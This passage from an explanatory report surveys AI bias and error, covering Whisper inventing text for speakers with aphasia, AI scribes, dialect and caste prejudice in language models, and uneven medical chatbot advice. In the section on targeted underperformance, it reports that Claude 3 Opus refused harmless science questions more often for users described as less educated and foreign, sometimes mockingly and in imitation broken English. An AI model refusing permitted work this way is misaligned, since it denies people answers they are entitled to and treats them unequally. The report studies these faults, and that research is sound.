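Koenecke and colleagues propose that long pauses cause Whisper to invent text. Their speakers with aphasia were silent, or too quiet to detect, for 41% of the recorded time, against 15% for the control group. But their data only partly support this explanation. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text were only slightly more silent on average than the others (42.4% against 40.6%). The researchers also estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant, using a regression. The extra silence in aphasic speech raised the estimated odds of invented text by a factor of about 1.3, and having aphasia raised them by a further factor of about 1.4, although the second estimate is less certain. Other features of aphasic speech may therefore contribute too.

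The evidence that silence can cause the fault is much stronger. Zolkepli gave large-v3, a 2023 version of Whisper, 42 clips of room noise with no speech. The correct output was an empty transcript, but the model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips. It also wrote words for 97% of 600 music clips and for almost all of 4,421 real recordings in which a separate detector had found no voice.

Such rates depend heavily on how testers run the model. On the same collection of city sounds, Aparin and colleagues measured 96% for large-v3, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, measured 76%, probably because the second team discarded more of the doubtful output before counting. None of these tests compared groups of people or used recordings from clinics, so they help explain the disparity but do not add to the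 evidence for it.

### Fixes and their costs

The simplest fix is to run a voice detector first and give Whisper only the audio that contains speech. Zolkepli accepts that detectors and similar filters help, but points out that they leave the model unchanged. Some popular software for running Whisper lacks the model's own checks, so a company using it has to add replacements.

Three methods published in 2026 change the model or its internal signals:

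| Method | Tested on | Invented text before | Invented text after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with silent clips and real speech (Zolkepli) | 42 clips of room noise | 61.9% | 2.4% | English word error rate rises from 3.5% to 4.1%, and accuracy across 58 languages falls |
| Removing a signal from the decoder when speech seems unlikely (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | Three sound collections, three sizes of Whisper | 31.3% | 3.7% | The system rejects between 0.4% and 10% of real speech clips |
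| Adjusting signals in the encoder (Aparin and colleagues) | 26,963 clips without speech | 86.9% | 27.3% | On one Chinese test, the character error rate rises from 9% to 60% |

The 2.4% in the first row is one clip out of 42. The retrained model still produced words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech.

Zolkepli also explains that retraining Whisper to stay silent on noise can make it less likely to write anything, including real speech. Developers of a Malay version had added noise recordings to its training for this purpose. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the short phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli's retraining used both silent clips and synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so the model had to learn when they were real. It then recovered 82.7% of the spoken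 phrases.

This trade-off matters for people whose speech is quiet, slow or broken by pauses. A system that rejects doubtful audio could remove invented sentences from patients' records, but it could also remove real symptoms. The three teams measured this drawback on standard speech collections, such as recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud, and reported no separate results for speakers with aphasia.

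### How one model's fault reaches other products

A product built on Whisper starts with Whisper's faults. Further training may reduce them, but two Malay versions that developers had trained on noise still wrote words for 35.7% and 16.7% of the silent clips they were tested on. Nabla's tool is also a fine-tuned version of Whisper, but no published test shows how often it invents text.

The fault might also pass to models trained on Whisper's transcripts. Developers often run Whisper over a large amount of audio and train a new model to reproduce the transcripts, which is much cheaper than paying people to transcribe. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were trained this way. NVIDIA's Granary, a collection of speech with machine-made transcripts, supplied training data for two more recognisers, Canary and Parakeet.

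These developers filter out bad transcripts first. Zolkepli argues that this hides the problem without fixing it, because the new model is then trained on almost no examples of silence paired with an empty transcript. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli tested none of these four models, and Canary's developers had added recordings without speech to its training data for this reason. The measurements so far come from modified copies of Whisper.

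### AI note-takers in use

Nabla's tool is one of many AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A typical scribe uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the consultation and a language model to turn the transcript into a note. Either can introduce errors, so a mistake in an AI-written note may not come from Whisper.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They used AI models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors and then to try to refute each reported error. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. For telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded what patients had said as findings from a physical examination. In one call, the doctor said that an examination was not possible, but the note had a physical-examination section describing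 the patient's rash.

The headline rate depends on how strict the reviewers are. In a sample of the notes, Fox and colleagues found that the share with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%. Clinicians who checked 33 of the confirmed errors agreed with 32. The study is good evidence that scribes make such errors, but it involved no real patients and did not compare groups, so it cannot show who is harmed by them.

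Most evidence from live use comes from the people involved. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025 and found that 141 were using AI scribes. Of these, 32% said errors occurred often or always, but 55% thought the notes were better than standard ones and 80% said they spent less time on documentation.

*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published in July by the watchdog Healthwatch England, combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. One patient found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and recognised it only because they worked in healthcare. Staff eventually corrected it, but the patient called the experience "very traumatising". Another, who has a communication disability, said the AI-written notes did not match what they remembered or had meant to say.

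Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, gives further cases from the watchdog's warning. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so a patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These accounts are evidence of the second grade, errors in live use. The patient with the wrong diagnosis comes closest to the third grade, an injury to an identified person, but the account is anonymous and includes no mention of wrong treatment. Healthwatch England names no products, so nothing connects the errors to Whisper. It also says nobody yet knows whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. Patients told Healthwatch England they feared scribes would work less well for people with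 speech differences or regional accents, but 44 volunteered accounts are not enough to show whether they do.

### Would a test for clinics have caught the fault?

A test of Whisper on patients with aphasia would almost certainly have revealed that it invents text. At the 1.7% rate that Koenecke and colleagues measured, a tester who compared 175 segments (about 45 minutes of speech) with the audio would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that contained invented text. About 250 segments from the control group would have given the same chance, so testers did not need disabled speakers to discover the fault.

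They would have needed them, and many more recordings, to discover the disparity. By the formula used earlier for comparing two error rates, a test needs about 9,000 segments per group to have a good chance of telling 1.7% from 1.2%. Koenecke and colleagues had fewer in each group. A large provider could afford such a test, but a single clinic probably could not.

Testers would also have needed recordings that include the silence in a real consultation while the doctor types or examines the patient, most of which is missing from tests on neatly cut sentences. Zolkepli searched two audio collections drawn partly from YouTube for signs of invented text. They appeared in 0.41% of clips from the collection that its makers had cut to the spoken parts, and in 54.7% of clips from the uncut one. Testers would also have had to look for whole invented sentences, because the usual measure, word error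 rate, can hide them. Ten invented words in a consultation of 1,500 words add less than one percentage point to that rate.

Even buyers with a clear use in mind do not always ask for such tests. Ontario's government approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors. According to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026), nine of them invented information or suggested treatments nobody had discussed. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommended that the province's purchasing agency require evidence of bias testing before choosing an AI system, or do the testing itself. The agency agreed to ask vendors for results in future, but refused to give accuracy and bias more weight when scoring bids.

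Nabla also had a defined use, and it knew about the fault. A clinical test would have measured how often its version invented text and for which patients. Nabla needed to know this before deciding whether a doctor's quick review was enough. Because the tool erased its recordings, clinics could not measure this later from their own consultations.

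## Language models that judge people by dialect, education or caste

An employer or landlord can give someone's words to a language model and ask what they show about the person. Even if the words are transcribed perfectly, the answer may depend on the person's dialect and can count against them. The evidence comes mostly from audit experiments, in which researchers change only a person's group or manner of speech and compare the outputs. These experiments did not involve real applicants for jobs, homes or loans.

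### One message in two dialects

Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have studied prejudice about speech with the matched-guise method. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or accents and rate the speaker's character. If the ratings differ, the way of speaking must be the reason.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, a study published in *Nature*, adapted the method to language models. They compared standard American English with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The test works like this:

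1. The researchers take a message in African American English. One writer says, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and gives the reason: "cus they be feelin too real". The word "be" marks something that happens regularly.
2. They pair it with a standard English version, which starts "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real".
3. They put each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [the message] tends to be".
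4. They record how probable the model makes each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
5. They compare the two probabilities. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the model would associate laziness more with African American English.
6. They repeat this with many messages and several wordings of the unfinished sentence.

The prompt never mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets paired with standard English translations. They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects, which gave less control but were more realistic, because two applicants rarely write the same thing. Both sets gave similar results.

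The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard spelling could explain the results.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the findings are about models that companies have since replaced.

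### Jobs, convictions and sentences

For the employment test, the researchers replaced the adjectives with occupations. On average, the models associated jobs of any kind less with people who wrote in African American English. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to be less prestigious, although the strength of the association accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

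The researchers also gave the models hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a message from the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the message was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

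Those averages mostly reflect old models, because 60 of the sentencing test's 72 combinations of model version, wording and set of tweets involved GPT-2, RoBERTa or T5. But the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went in the same direction. T5 was the only exception among the five models, because of one of its smaller versions.

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are artificial. A tweet about a bad dream contains no evidence of guilt, so the model has little to base a verdict on except its associations with the dialect. A real case file would contain relevant evidence, and the experiment cannot show whether that evidence would outweigh the effect of dialect.

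### Training against open racism

Developers train models on people's ratings partly to stop them from producing offensive text. This seems to have worked for open racism. In the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when the researchers asked about them directly. When they gave it text in African American English without mentioning race, the strongest were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

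The researchers compared these associations with surveys from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 that asked Americans to choose adjectives for African Americans. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers and more negative than those in any of the surveys.

To test the effect of training on human ratings, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with GPT-3.5, which did. The open associations were clearly more favourable in GPT-3.5, but the hidden ones showed no significant change. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may also have differed in other ways, and the statistical test used nine wordings per model. It is good evidence that the training did not remove the hidden bias, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on that bias. Larger models also showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice.

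Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they recognise it, but do not train models to treat the two dialects equally. *Rejected Dialects* examines reward models, which learn to predict which answers people will prefer and then supply the ratings used to train a language model. Their accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on average for African American English, and they often scored texts in the dialect below matching texts in mainstream English. Training with such a reward model could reinforce the bias that the training is supposed to reduce.

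### Bias that standard tests miss

The indirect bias tests mentioned earlier come from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found little or no bias. One test used questions that could not be answered from the information provided, and GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

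They then gave eight models a word-association test. One prompt lists school subjects and asks the model to write "girl" or "boy" after each. The scoring rule, set out in the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), is in this case:

bias = (share of "girl" subjects that are humanities) + (share of "boy" subjects that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype, 1 means a complete stereotype, and −1 means its complete reverse. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another answer, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

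The eight models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, which covered race, gender, religion and health. Racial bias was strongest for the word "black" and weaker for African names. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people, which may explain part of that difference.

In a second test, which measured bias in decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then asked it which should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post. Bai and colleagues found that bias was generally weaker in decisions than in word associations. It also did not always disfavour the disadvantaged group, as the models tended to favour gay candidates.

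In this test, the model must choose between two people. One of the standard tests that GPT-4 passed consisted instead of 70 separate yes-or-no decisions, and the answers barely differed between groups. The risk may therefore depend on how an employer uses the model, since ranking applicants against each other could bring out a bias that scoring each one against a fixed list does not.

### Housing and education

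African American English and standard American English differ in prestige as well as in the race people associate with them, so comparing only these two makes it hard to tell which difference affects a model's judgement. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University in Canada added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, a more and a less prestigious variety from the same country. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning and tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models assessed the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, producing more than half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady". The researchers found that models associated the dialects with different stereotypes, so the effect is not limited to the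 models in the *Nature* study.

A model can also give people worse answers because of who they seem to be. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, changing only the person's education. The percentages of science questions that three models answered correctly were:

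| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment, although in a related one it scored two or three percentage points lower for less educated users. Claude 3 Opus did much worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so its results look more like distraction than prejudice.

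Some of Claude's lost accuracy may have come from refusals, because the researchers counted a refusal as a failure to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Low education alone did not have this effect, as Claude refused only 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans. It would not tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead, but it answered the same question when there was no biography. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some were written in imitation broken English.

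People rarely describe themselves before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures. But chatbots can now remember personal details from earlier conversations, so a model may have similar information even if the user doesn't repeat it.

Dialect can also lower a model's accuracy, even when the prompt includes no biography. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in other varieties of English and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%. In several dialects, three grammatical features, including "y'all" and leaving out "is" or "are", explained most of the drop.

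### Money advice by gender and caste

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o for financial advice on behalf of invented people in India and collected 31,734 answers. The prompts varied details such as gender, caste, age, education and home district. GPT-4o also had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following its advice.

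When the prompts did not mention caste or district, the estimates before advice averaged 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women, which is 60% higher for men. Some very large estimates for older people raised these averages. The median was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, which is 8% higher for men. After the advice, the medians were 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women.

GPT-4o's estimates also varied by caste. India's official categories include Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, all historically disadvantaged, and a General category for everyone else. After advice, the estimates for the General category averaged about 280,000 rupees. They were about 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes, 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes and 73,000 lower for Other Backward Classes. Without caste in the prompt, the estimates were close to those for the General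 category.

Mahajan also reports that naming the person's district reduced the initial gender gap from 60% to 2.5%, and suggests that GPT-4o relies less on gender when it has other information. Age could also explain the drop. Mahajan writes that the caste prompts all used 25-year-olds, but the paper's tables list 13 ages for those prompts and only one for the district prompts. The small sums in the district results are also consistent with young people. Since the gender gap was largest at older ages, leaving out older people could have shrunk it even if naming the district had no effect.

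Even an accurate average is a poor basis for advising an individual. A well-paid woman gets worse advice if it is based on an estimate that she is poor. A defender of GPT-4o could say that its output describes India accurately, since women and disadvantaged castes do have less money on average. Its estimates did follow real differences between places, and most correlations with states' economic output per person were above 0.8.

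The evidence that the advice itself differed is weaker. A second language model compared the answers and found that men got more advice about investing and starting businesses, while women got more about cautious saving and community support. A human reviewer checked a sample of 200 of its judgements and agreed with 97% of them. But a simple keyword count found little difference in the topics covered.

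Other tests of financial advice are less alarming. *Same Question, Smaller Answer*, from the blog SmarterArticles (2026), describes two such studies. Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson compared 33 language models and found that the share of savings the models recommended putting into equities differed between men and women by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Taha Choukhmane and colleagues used prompts written by 1,000 American adults, mainly with the newer model GPT-5.2, and found that following the advice would bring most people closer to what economists consider sound behaviour. This is encouraging, although it is only an average.

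### From an audit to a real decision

Hofmann and colleagues note that employers already use AI to select staff, sometimes by analysing applicants' social media posts, and that dialect prejudice might therefore already be affecting decisions. Their experiments cannot show that this is happening. For a speaker of African American English to lose a job this way, the employer must use a language model to assess applicants, the model must be given text in the dialect, and the person making the decision must follow the model's assessment.

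The second condition, that the dialect reaches the model, may not hold for CVs, because most people write them in standard English. Dialect is more likely to appear in social media posts, chat messages or transcripts of recorded interviews. The tests are weaker evidence about lending, because Mahajan measured advice to savers, not decisions about loans. To measure the effect on real applicants, researchers would need an employer's or lender's records, including the model's input, its score for each person and what staff then decided.

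*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested a product on the market, Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to questions written in minoritised English dialects. Typing errors made the problem worse. Shoppers who write in those dialects may well be getting worse service, but the audit used the researchers' own prompts and did not measure losses to shoppers.

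### What a defined use would change

If a landlord wanted a model to sort tenancy applications, defining its use would mean specifying who applies, which dialects they write in and what the model's output decides. Testers could then write the same application in each dialect and compare the scores. They would not need to know who would make a good tenant, because every version should get the same score.

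Such a test could be fairly small. Detecting a gap as large as the one in the conviction experiment (68.7% against 62.1%) takes about 810 texts in each dialect, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Smaller gaps would take many more.

Defining the use may also show that the model does not need to judge character. The landlord could ask for income and references and leave out the personal statement. A savings adviser could ask customers what they earn, so the model does not need to guess their income from their gender or caste.

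The associations would still be in the model, though. Relins and Birks point out that developers of a narrow system can look for gaps and historical bias in its training data and give under-represented groups more weight. A landlord who pays to use a general-purpose model cannot do this, because the bias comes from an enormous collection of text that somebody else chose. Rufus also shows that a use can be defined too loosely, since "helping people shop" does not specify which varieties of English it has to understand.

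*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form new social biases, beyond those from their original training data, as they try out options and adapt to the results. A landlord whose system learned from its earlier choices of tenant would therefore have to repeat the test while the system was in use.

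## Chatbots that give medical advice

A company that sells its chatbot as a general assistant may have none of the legal duties of a medical device maker, such as a company that sells blood-pressure monitors, even if the chatbot advises someone with chest pain. Medical device law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and regulators work out that intention mainly from what the maker claims.

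### How a chatbot stays outside device law

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this rule to chatbots in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). A model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims. A model probably is a device if it was built or adapted for medicine, or if its developer makes medical claims about it. The developer then needs clinical evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended in normal use.

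In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from intended use. Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, including certain tools that advise health professionals who can review the basis for the advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients. But the FDA leaves low-risk wellness products alone if they make no claim to diagnose or treat disease, a policy it clarified in 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA relaxes restrictions over wearables and AI decision making tools* (2026).

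In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no policy changes. The paper lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks, according to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device as a product that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose. The manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising help determine that purpose. Under the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in healthcare. The AI Act's duties are separate from those in this regulation.

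The hardest case so far is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI had reported that roughly 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, according to Dataconomy (2026). In its marketing, OpenAI says the new product is not for diagnosis or symptom screening. Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, in *AI in Medicine* (2026), argues that this disclaimer is not enough to exempt the product from FDA regulation, especially since OpenAI knows what people ask.

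Many specialists in Britain share this view of disclaimers. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records a February 2026 meeting of people from industry, medicine, regulation and research. They thought that whether a product is a medical device should depend on what it actually does and the risk it poses. They also recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. The report is not MHRA policy, but under the agency's July 2026 guidance on AI note-takers, disclaimers are inadequate where better design could reduce the risk, as Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* explains.

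The delegates also noted that a maker that restricts its product to the uses it has tested may lose users to general chatbots that answer anything. UpDoc, an American company, restricted its product. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it announced FDA clearance in June 2026 for what it calls the first medical device with a language model that talks to patients. IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device* describes a much narrower use than that suggests, in which the product logs blood sugar and other data and carries out insulin instructions set by a physician. A general chatbot with no medical claims can discuss insulin doses without any clearance.

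### The same emergency with a different patient

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave each of 1,000 emergency-department cases 32 different patient backgrounds, leaving the clinical details unchanged. Nine language models recommended how urgently to see the patient, which tests to order, what treatment to give and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations in total, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), published by Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

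The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments more often for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later paper that summarises the study. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often, and nothing in the clinical details explained the difference.

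So a disadvantaged patient could get too little care or too much. A poor patient might miss a scan that would have found a bleed, while a gay patient with a sprained ankle might face questions about their mental health. The later paper reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences in care. But a test that changes only one label works better for sexuality than for homelessness, because someone with no home to recover in may need a hospital bed that another patient does not.

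### How the patient writes

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom reveal how they write, even if they don't mention their income or race. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes the advice. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each one in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. For example, they swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added typing errors, extra spaces, or anxious or colourful language.

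Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the four, then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or other resource. Models often vary their answers even when the question stays the same, so the researchers counted only the change beyond that ordinary variation. For the question of managing at home, some of the results were:

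| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed from seeking care to staying at home | Wrongly changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The figures are percentage points above the ordinary variation, and the last column uses only cases for which the researchers had clinicians' answers. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but did not clearly make advice to stay at home more common. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described a rise of 7 to 9% in advice to self-manage, but in the paper that figure covers changed advice in either direction.

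The models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones when the message contained extra spaces. After most alterations to the message, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise women than men against seeing a clinician.

Gourabathina and colleagues chose some of the alterations to represent vulnerable patients. Extra spaces and typing errors stood in for limited English, which is a crude substitute for how second-language speakers write. The researchers used Llama-3-8B to produce some of the rewrites and to judge all the answers, including its own. They interpret the results as evidence that the models are brittle, and do not claim that a given change will always shift the advice in the same direction.

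Unlike the earlier study, the follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that most of the five models it tested recommended unnecessary care more often than the ten physicians did. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the average physician (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the patient used colourful language.

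Rewriting the cases could have accidentally changed their medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the altered versions, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight model. This is stronger evidence than the earlier study provided that style affects the models' answers but not doctors'. But unnecessary visits and tests are a different harm from missed care, and they would most affect people who pay for their own treatment.

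### Newer models and more careful tests

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some later tests have found much less difference between groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models cases of patients in pain that differed only in race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

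The result for opioid prescribing is less certain because their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which are smaller or older than the best models now available.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's group. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Young and Matthews also cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical AI agent took different actions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Researchers can mistake this instability for prejudice if their tests don't account for it.

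The largest remaining effects may come from disadvantages other than race. Another audit that Young and Matthews cite examined emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race while paying less attention to other kinds of disadvantage, much as they suppressed open racism but left prejudice about dialect in place.

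ChatGPT Health has had one independent test of this sort. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, varying race, gender, barriers such as lack of insurance, and whether somebody played down the symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, race, gender and access barriers had no significant effect, but the odds of a shift to less urgent advice were nearly 12 times as high when somebody played down the symptoms.

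Both the alarming finding and the reassuring one depend on very few emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the headline rate of 51.6% represents 33 wrong answers out of 64, and that all 64 answers came from four cases, each presented in 16 versions. Dataconomy notes that the study's margins of error are also wide enough to allow for medically important differences between groups.

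Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested whether the answer format affected the advice, using other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. On the original study's four emergencies, however, six models gave insufficiently urgent advice more often in free text (50% of answers) than in the original format (17%). All the free-text failures recommended seeing someone the same day, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to an emergency department immediately. Many of the answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they noticed certain signs.

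The same model can be safer in one setting than in another, so a tester needs to know which setting the product is for. A patient at home types a message and may answer follow-up questions, while a hospital's software may require a single category.

### Errors overall, and the case for using AI

A model that treats every group alike may still give everyone bad advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; results updated in 2026) is a benchmark of how often models give bad medical advice, with 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, counting both harmful recommendations and the omission of necessary ones.

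The 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools in the main analysis each made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested proceeding cautiously.

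These rates do not estimate how many patients come to harm. The scoring was strict about advice that a model implied but did not state, and a doctor would normally review a plan before acting on it. The questions also came from doctors, who describe symptoms more precisely than most patients. Wu and colleagues do not report error rates by patients' race, sex or income, so the benchmark cannot show which patients the errors would affect.

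Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than following any of the models tested. In a trial with 101 general physicians, those who could use GPT-5.4 produced better plans than those limited to conventional resources, though many AI systems working alone scored higher than both groups.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports an even more favourable result, from a study published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

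Those large differences are a strong argument, on these tasks, against barring AI from diagnosis until it makes no mistakes. But they are averages over all cases, and do not show whether the advantage was equally large for different groups of patients. Simulated cases also leave out some difficulties of real consultations. A patient with limited English may struggle to answer the system's questions, and one who cannot afford a scan gains little from a system that is good at ordering scans.

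Human doctors can be biased too. Young and Matthews review evidence that American doctors undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. In another study they cite, 60% of women in an emergency department received pain relief, compared with 67% of men with similar pain scores. A model with a small bias could therefore be an improvement on doctors. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors and models the same cases and compare the gaps between patient groups as well as the overall scores.

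### Acne prescriptions in Utah

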